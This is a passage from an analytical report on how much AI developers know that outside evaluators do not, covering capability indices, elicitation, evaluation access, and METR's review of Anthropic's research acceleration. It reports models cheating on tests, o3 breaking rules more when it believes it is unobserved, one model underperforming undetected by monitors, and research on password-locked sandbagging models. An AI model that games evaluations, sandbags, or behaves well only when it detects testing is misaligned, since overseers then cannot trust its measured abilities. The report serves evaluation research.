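| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI had trained o3 by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace. GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

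The METR researchers think that OpenAI's models improved in different ways at different times. Suppose a company's models gain 14 points on the index every year. In the first year, 13 points come from better reasoning and one from better prediction. In the second, six come from reasoning and eight from prediction. The index rises by the same amount in both years, but the loss falls much faster in the second.

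Ivanov's data suggest that both kinds of improvement matter. Among open-weight models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall. Ivanov warns that the proportion could differ at the leading companies.

A weakness of the hypothesis is that it requires gains from reasoning to have slowed at about the time that gains from prediction increased, and by about the same amount. That could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from reasoning to prediction, but its loss figures do not show whether it did.

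The indices may also be too imprecise to detect a modest change. Epoch AI's estimate for a single model can be off by about three points either way. A pace of 14 points a year adds 10.5 points over nine months. Doubling that pace would add another 10.5 points, which should be visible, but increasing it by a quarter would add only 2.6, less than the possible error in a single estimate. dprkay suggests that indices may tend to produce straight lines anyway, because people design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do.

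### What outsiders had inferred

Outsiders had been estimating the pace of AI progress from public scores for some time. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared four measures of ability. Its researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date. They then tested how well each curve, fitted only to earlier data, predicted the next six months of results.

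Three of Epoch AI's four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fitted the data best, one for models that reason before answering and one for models that don't. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise rate. The fourth measure did not accelerate. Models taking that test had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions companies had not focused on in training. Epoch AI also warned that the three accelerating measures relied heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

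The acceleration Epoch AI detected began in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. An OpenAI employee watching only the company's loss would have missed it, because the loss was nearly flat at the time. Outsiders could not have seen the 2026 change from the Epoch index alone.

Public data can also show each company's pace separately. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the overall pace jumped in 2024 because OpenAI's did, and OpenAI's models set most of the records at the time. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic was getting the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year or so after OpenAI, though many people attribute the change to AI systems helping with research. On nostalgebraist's view, each company has sped up once, and Anthropic's doubling does not mean that another will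 follow.

METR's last update before OpenAI's disclosure came two days earlier, on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) assessed public models on abilities useful for AI research and concluded that these abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR was right about the general direction, but it could not have learned from public models that OpenAI's base models had started to improve so quickly.

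Outsiders can estimate a trend well even when they measure each model badly. METR's best-known chart plots the length of tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the tasks take people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the chart to allow for uncertainty about those human times. One plausible kind of error changed the estimated task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time of the task length changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects every model equally shifts the whole line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias, that METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data needed to test it.

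### What publication settled

Much of the insiders' advantage disappeared, by the transfer test, once OpenAI released its figures. Anyone could then see, without having trained a frontier model, that the company's base models had barely improved for almost three years and then improved quickly. Raschka had already argued that pretraining had not reached a plateau, and now had figures from one of the most secretive companies to support this. METR took only two days to estimate the change in slope.

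OpenAI could answer several of the remaining questions by stating how much computing power it used for each model, correcting for the change of tokenizer and reporting the loss on other kinds of text. Outsiders cannot yet check the 13 figures because the code OpenAI used for the test is private. An evaluator with access to the base models could measure their loss on a separate collection of text, as Ivanov did with open-weight models.

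Checking loss figures would matter more if governments based limits on them, because a developer can change a model's loss without changing what the model can do. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. Its loss on any text containing a Z would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Kaplan agrees that loss is a good research tool but worries about less extreme versions of this problem. According to oaoage, Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about how much weight to give loss, even though both have access to years of internal data.

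The cause of an acceleration is harder to establish, even with inside evidence. METR's investigators saw confidential material for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain. dprkay redrew the report's public graph with different trend lines and found that several fitted the points reasonably well. In some, Anthropic's progress doubled in speed, while in others it jumped once and then became about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast. dprkay also noted that the report quotes an Anthropic researcher who favoured an explanation other than AI, but that Anthropic redacted the explanation.

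Insiders have an advantage in timing. OpenAI's staff had each model's loss as soon as they measured it, while the public had to wait until late November. A single low figure in February would not have established a new trend, so staff still needed results from several models to be confident of one. A regulator that received each figure when OpenAI recorded it could have recognised the change at about the same time as staff did.

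## Skill at drawing out what a model can do

A model's score on a hacking test can vary with who runs the test, because it depends on how they prompt the model, which tools they give it and how long they let it work, whereas its loss on a given text should be the same whoever measures it. If a company's staff are better than outsiders at drawing out what a model can do, they could see a danger that outsiders miss, even when both groups test the same model.

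### Why a score is a minimum

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can establish a lower limit on a model's ability but not an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether a tester has found the best approach to drawing out that ability. For example, if a model breaks into a test server, the tester knows it can do so, but if it fails, the tester has learned only that one approach did not work.

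Researchers call the search for better approaches elicitation. Let S(m) be the score a model earns with method m. A tester tries a set of methods T, which is part of a larger set M containing every method that someone could feasibly use. Then:

Measured score = the highest S(m) for any m in T

Full ability = the highest S(m) for any m in M

Elicitation gap = full ability − measured score

The gap cannot be negative, because M contains everything in T. Suppose a model attempts 100 hacking tasks, with these invented results:

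| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 12 |
| Better prompt | 18 |
| Better prompt and tools | 35 |
| The same, with 20 times as much computing | 52 |
| The same, after extra training | 60 |

An outsider limited to the first three methods would report 35, and an employee who could use all five would report 60. If a method that neither has thought of would solve 70, the outsider's gap is 35 and the employee's is 10. They can't calculate these gaps without knowing about the 70, but they can measure the employee's advantage, because the difference between the gaps (35 − 10) equals the difference between the scores (60 − 35). A company could show how much better its staff are at elicitation by letting an outside team test the same model on the same tasks and publishing both scores.

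A test score shows the minimum a model can do only if its successes are genuine. A model that finds the answer key has not shown that it can solve the problem. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability.

The methods that belong in M depend on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if the worry is misuse, only the abilities that people can draw out matter, so testers need to outdo the attackers but don't necessarily need to reach the model's limit. They think testers can probably do this against amateurs but perhaps not against a hostile state. A model acting on its own is harder to assess, because it might use abilities that no human tester found.

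### Prompts, tools and computing time

Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed early evidence on elicitation in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They measured each improvement by how much extra training computation would have raised the score equally. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a chosen task, typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training. The review relied on other people's published results for models that are now old, but it showed that developers had not necessarily found everything their models could do.

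Prompting is the easiest method. Anyone with access to the model can reword the task, add worked examples or ask the model to plan before it acts.

Tools and scaffolding usually take more work. Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and try again after a mistake. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case from 2024 in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw in a standard benchmark. With scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could make several. The Google researchers who built Naptime had not trained GPT-4 Turbo and did not need to know how OpenAI had trained it.

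Scaffolding can still change the result of a careful comparison. In 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by what they did in a live network, using network traffic and computer logs instead of the models' own claims. Claude Mythos scored 80 and GPT-5.6 Sol 46, while Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. But the ranking did not hold when the firm paired Sonnet 5 with inexpensive extra software, as The Next Web reported in *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. An official who had dismissed Sonnet 5 because of its rank would have been relying on a result that depended on the test set-up.

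People also keep inventing better scaffolding. In its 2024 account of when to test models, AISI listed new agent frameworks from third parties among the developments that can reveal new abilities in an existing model.

More computing time lets a model pursue a longer line of work or make more attempts. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined how much this matters, using up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, which is ten to a thousand times the usual limits. When a model ran short of room in its context window, it summarised its earlier work and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, and the researchers compared runs with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. They deliberately kept the methods simple, so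 a specialist might get better performance from the same models.

Larger token budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics and some programming tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect on hacking as a time horizon, a measure of task length like METR's but set at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The best models' horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a tester with little computing power would have underestimated both the models' abilities and their rate of improvement.

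A tight token limit cuts off the hardest tasks first, because they take the most tokens. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a job that would take a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model with a limit below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours.

Extra computing does not always help. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual computing budget. AISI thinks larger budgets help most when an agent can check its own work, as a hacker can by trying an exploit. In a July note on metrics, METR (2026) says a raw score is adequate if extra computing barely changes it, but if extra computing helps a lot, the metric has to account for the amount used.

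### Retraining a model that hides an ability

Better prompts and tools may achieve little if a model is deliberately underperforming. Researchers have studied this by building models with a known, hidden ability and then trying to recover it.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested ways to draw out hidden abilities in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to restore the full ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality answers was often enough, and could even restore abilities in subjects those answers did not cover. When the researchers had no good examples but could score the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good examples, which testers may lack if a model's hidden ability exceeds their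 own.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made the ability harder to recover. Besides using passwords, they trained some models to scramble their internal signals whenever the password was missing. On multiple-choice questions, clever prompting recovered the hidden knowledge, but directly adjusting the models' internal signals did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the scrambled models. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever a tester can do it.

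In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting models trained to underperform. The testers could not reliably identify those models. Further training on a single correct answer restored the models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform. This ambiguity matters less to someone who only needs to know what the model can do than to someone investigating deception, because the restored score measures the model's ability either way.

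All these models hid an ability because researchers had trained them to. A model that learned to hide one during ordinary training might be harder to unlock, and the experiments can't rule that out.

Safeguards cause a simpler kind of underperformance, since a tester learns nothing about a model's skill from a refusal. A tester with only the public version can try to get round its safeguards, but if the model still fails at a hacking task, the cause might be either weak ability or strong safeguards.

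Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model and removed its refusals to test what a well-resourced attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how they used reinforcement learning to train one version on biological-threat tasks with a web browser and another on hacking contests in a coding environment. Both versions scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level in each field. The biology version may have been slightly better than existing open-weight models.

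Only OpenAI could run this experiment before the release, but afterwards anyone with enough computing power could repeat or improve on it. OpenAI's result is still a lower bound, but a fairly informative one for misuse, because few attackers would have more training expertise or better equipment.

### How much of the advantage is skill

An insider's advantage in elicitation can come from skill, permission or budget. Skill means knowing which prompts, tools and training will work. Permission means being allowed to fine-tune the model, turn off its safeguards and examine its internals. Budget means having computing power and time with the model.

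There is little evidence that insiders are much more skilled. Google's researchers dramatically improved an OpenAI model's score, and McFadyen and colleagues got large gains from methods they describe as simple. Staff probably do know more about a new model's quirks, since they have worked with it for months and may have trained it to use particular software. But they can remove part of this advantage by sharing what they know in writing. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided a guide for outside assessors on setting up its coding agent, Codex. An outside team may need to talk to staff to learn the rest, but nothing in these studies suggests that it would have to train a frontier model first.

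### Permission to look inside

Permission makes a bigger difference. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that tests relying only on a model's outputs are becoming less trustworthy because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test might behave differently in real use.

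Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's written reasoning to measure how statements about being tested affect its behavior. When they removed these statements, the rate at which o3 secretly broke rules rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted them, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer could not have run this experiment because customers cannot edit o3's reasoning.

A model's written reasoning does not always show that it suspects a test. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be being tested 0.8% of the time, while its internal signals suggested unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. Someone who could read all of the model's reasoning but not its activations would have missed most of these cases.

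Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have the raw chain of thought, the right to fine-tune, versions with weaker safeguards, and the model's activations. If a company can dampen the internal signals that a model produces when it detects a possible test, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do that too. Its general rule is that outsiders should get whatever access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that something else would work as well.

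Apollo has an interest in this argument because evaluating models is its business. White-box methods also have weaknesses. In AISI's auditing game, methods that examined the models' internals looked promising but were not reliable. Astra underperformed without its monitors detecting it, even though OpenAI had full access to the model. These failures weaken the claim that white-box access would reveal the truth, but they leave the case for parity largely intact. If a company cites a model's internal signals as evidence of safety, outsiders need to see those signals to check the claim, even if the evidence is imperfect.

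Under the transfer test, an advantage based on permission ends when the company gives outsiders that permission. For example, Apollo's staff could study edited reasoning without joining OpenAI once OpenAI allowed it. Whether the law should require such access is a separate question.

### What METR could check

METR's tests of two OpenAI models show how much an outside team can learn with better access. METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR considered whether the model might speed up AI research more than tenfold, copy itself and operate beyond human control, or sabotage its own evaluations. GPT-5 completed half of the software tasks that take professionals about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR concluded that the model did not pose a catastrophic risk in any of these ways.

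METR needed to know whether GPT-5 was strategically underperforming. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's full reasoning, and METR used another AI system to review it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that this review helped establish that strategic underperformance was unlikely and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

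The checklist covers facts that testing alone cannot establish. For example, a model's reasoning is good evidence only if the company has not trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent, and outsiders usually have to ask the company whether it has. METR still relied on OpenAI's word for these answers, but this is much narrower than deferring to OpenAI about the overall risk, because a specific answer can later turn out to be false, and an outsider with access to the training records could check it.

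For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version of the model as well as the final one. This removed the obvious obstacles, but METR still could not get a reliable score, because Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffolding. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate of the length of task that Sol completes half the time depended on what it did with such attempts:

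| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. METR had access to the model without its safeguards, but it lacked long tasks that the model could not cheat on. Deeper access to Sol would not have provided such tasks, and OpenAI's staff would have had the same problem if they had used METR's tasks.

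Confidentiality also limited what readers could conclude from the result. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public material. METR said the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

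### Days with a model, and a shared connection

Even an evaluator with every permission may run out of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days with a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers, and its usage limit kept them from running large tests.

McFadyen and colleagues' study shows how such limits affect a result. One cybersecurity benchmark had 71 tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, for a maximum of 17.75 billion tokens. Suppose a company's connection handles 2 million tokens a minute and three testers share it equally. Each tester would need about 18 days to use the full allowance, but at most 22 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A tester with five days would have to set a cap much closer to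 2.5 million than to 50 million, and AISI's figures suggest that the tester could then report a horizon of a few hours for a model capable of 14-hour tasks.

Money can be a problem too. Chris Canal, who heads the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would need unpublished software flaws, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. He would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments for them.

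Many evaluators also depend on the companies for computing power. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on a company's "good side" because access is voluntary, and attributed the short windows and usage limits to this.

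Budget is the easiest part of the companies' advantage to transfer to outside evaluators, since it involves no special knowledge. A company can start testing earlier or raise a usage limit, and a government can pay for tokens. If evaluators had three weeks and a dedicated connection, this part of the gap would mostly disappear. Companies may have commercial reasons not to wait that long, but those reasons don't make their staff better at assessing a model.

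### A network with no planted way in

In April 2026, AISI, an outside evaluator, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks, and in December its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the hardest one.

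Unlike earlier networks, which contained a weak point for the model to find, Zero Energy had no planted route and followed many practices that security specialists recommend. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

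| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models built and repaired their own tools and ran experiments to find a way in, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. But the conditions favoured them, because OpenAI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. The results do not show what a member of the public could do with either model, or how the models would fare against an alert security team.

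OpenAI's staff probably wouldn't have learned much more from the same test. Greater skill could not have raised a 100% success rate, though they might have found a faster or cheaper route. Better elicitation could have made more difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's results, because its failures do not prove that it could not succeed.

OpenAI reached the main conclusion before AISI did. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capability, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch, about two weeks before AISI published. AISI's results supported the rating for both models. AISI is an outside evaluator and designed its own test, but it relied on access to a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

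Another outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, left more room for doubt. Astra solved 39% of the security firm's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. A tester's skill and budget matter most when the score is zero, since someone else might find a method that works.

AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, which was long enough for runs with a median of 15.4 hours. A tester who had stopped GPT-6 Astra after 36 hours would have seen fewer than half of its successes. The computing for twelve runs at $168 each cost about $2,000, which almost any government could afford. A small country would find it harder to match the five months of specialist work, though it could share the test with others. It would also need OpenAI to switch off the safeguards.

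## What METR learned inside Anthropic in 2026

AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra were enough to test one model's hacking ability. Earlier that autumn, METR spent eleven weeks studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using internal records and staff interviews. METR's project is a fairly direct trial of the transfer test, because competent outsiders received much of what insiders have, and there is some record of what outsiders expected beforehand.

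### What METR could see

Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much AI had contributed to any change. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on these questions from August 12 to October 29, which comes to about 28 weeks of one person's work. METR published its findings on November 5.

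Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also lists staffing data and employee surveys. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers these dates among the most useful facts in the assessment because they put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as its public ones.

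| Kind of access | What METR got | Insider advantage it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Scores, training measurements, computing and staffing figures, surveys, forecasts | Sight of internal trends |
| Conversation | About 15 interviews with staff | Tacit knowledge |
| Hands-on use | No use of unreleased models | Access to unreleased models, and skill at elicitation |

Accounts of METR's hands-on access differ slightly. Lorica writes that METR did not have "unrestricted access" to unreleased models, which could mean that it had some. Brinsa writes that METR neither asked for access to those models nor got it. Anthropic supplied free tokens, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR mostly used them to analyse data.

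The project therefore can't show whether METR would have matched Anthropic's staff at elicitation, or what METR's evaluators would have noticed by using the models. METR also had to rely on Anthropic for the scores of unreleased models. If Anthropic's staff got better at elicitation during the year, some of the rise in scores could reflect their improved skill, and METR could not rerun the tests to find out.

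Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Even so, the access exceeded METR's expectations, according to Brinsa.

### About twice as fast

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks, such as making a program pass its tests, have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. It remains unclear how far the improvement extends to open-ended work, such as choosing which research question to pursue.

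The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared two slopes:

Acceleration = AECI points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ AECI points gained per year before

In the main analysis, the ratio was 1.9, so Anthropic made almost two years of progress at the old pace in one year. dprkay puts the recent slope at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

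| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. Suppose a new model solves 70 tasks out of 100 and its predecessor solved 40. A small gain in ability could account for the 30 extra tasks if they are all about equally hard, but the gain must have been much larger if they range from moderately to extremely hard. When METR varied its assumption about the distribution, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

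METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress might look slower than it was, which would make the later speedup look too large. Alternatively, other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's scores alone could be the better guide. Predictions for next year depend heavily on which explanation is right, and the published scores are not enough to determine that.

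Most of the METR team settled on a figure of about two, though METR said 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. Its judgment also relied on evidence other than AECI, most of which the public cannot see.

### How much of the change came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR called the judgment substantially uncertain.

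METR was more confident in ruling out one alternative, that Anthropic had simply begun to increase its training computation faster. It also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

The interviews help explain why AI's share of the speedup is so hard to estimate. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speedup. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

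In informal emoji polls on the company's messaging system, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People can misjudge their own speed, and faster individual work does not speed up model improvement by the same factor, since an experiment that takes minutes to set up may still wait days for a training run. Cotra noticed that the figure was close to the roughly tenfold speedup of researchers' labour that Cotra's model implied after several months of acceleration. The agreement is suggestive, but the model and the polls are both too rough to confirm each other.

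Anthropic staff with fuller access were also divided, so METR's uncertainty did not come mainly from being an outsider. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who also oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

On this question, a small outside team apparently reached about the same position as a senior insider within eleven weeks. This supports the view that insiders' advantage here was mostly data and conversation, which a company can share. The agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because METR used Anthropic's records and talked to its staff. METR also had years of experience evaluating models, so the result is little evidence of how a regulator without specialists would have done.

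### What the internal models added

Mowshowitz observes that someone could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that progress jumped once, when Mythos Preview appeared, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Newer unreleased models made that much less plausible, because progress continued to be faster than the old trend.

dprkay's preferred reading combines a jump at Mythos with progress at 1.63 times the earlier slope afterwards. The rival explanations give different forecasts, even though they describe much the same past. Starting from an old pace of about 15 points a year, they imply roughly the following:

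| Explanation | Points gained over the next year |
|---|---|
| A jump, then the old pace | 15 |
| A jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 25 |
| A lasting rise to 1.9 times the old pace | 29 |

The internal models are evidence against the forecast of 15, but they are much weaker evidence for choosing between 25 and 29. Two of them added little. They share dates with public models, and dprkay infers that they are different checkpoints of the same pretrained models. They differ from the public versions by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

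Access also changed the headline speedup estimate only slightly compared with METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had put the speedup at about 1.7 in the system card for one of its Haiku models, and that the estimate rose to 1.9 because of recent internal models.

The effect on outsiders' beliefs was larger. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, first author of the earlier study of password-locked models, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff as productive as if they did everything four times faster.

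Some outsiders had expected more. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and tried several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed.

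Cotra's simple model can reconcile Kwa's result with Greenblatt's expectation. In the model, doubling researchers' labour makes discoveries come about 1.4 times as fast. If discoveries normally supply half of all progress, the overall pace rises to about 1.2 times its old level (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.4), which is within Greenblatt's range. But Kwa's result was only a minimum, and METR's findings suggest that the true increase in output was far above it.

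Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone found this surprising. Insiders had been saying publicly that progress was speeding up, and the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported a speedup of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. This supports the deference argument because, if METR is right, someone who accepted Anthropic's published estimates would have been closer to the truth than several well-informed outsiders who relied on their own judgment.

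### A public estimate and a private one

Accepting Anthropic's public statements would have worked less well in August, when the company published a Risk Report covering February to July 2026. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the company's public position that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software and that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...", as Brinsa quotes the report.

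METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, its central estimate of the overall speedup was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also considered it plausible that the speedup exceeded two. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

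The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to two and how readily the company could imagine exceeding it. An official who deferred to Anthropic in August would have adopted the published sentence, which was more reassuring than the company's fuller view.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities, also uses a factor of two. According to Cotra, a company meets the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when it sees capabilities advancing, or expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's public report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already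 met it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. Still, Anthropic and METR could look at much the same evidence and disagree about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

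The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because models scored so well on its best task-based tests that the tests could no longer distinguish stronger models.

An earlier review shows that outsiders can add to a risk assessment even when insiders have more evidence. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also pointed out that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

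METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion about the risk if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic was right about the risk but had not shown it, and a reader who deferred to Anthropic would have missed the errors in its reasoning.

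### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's reports. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

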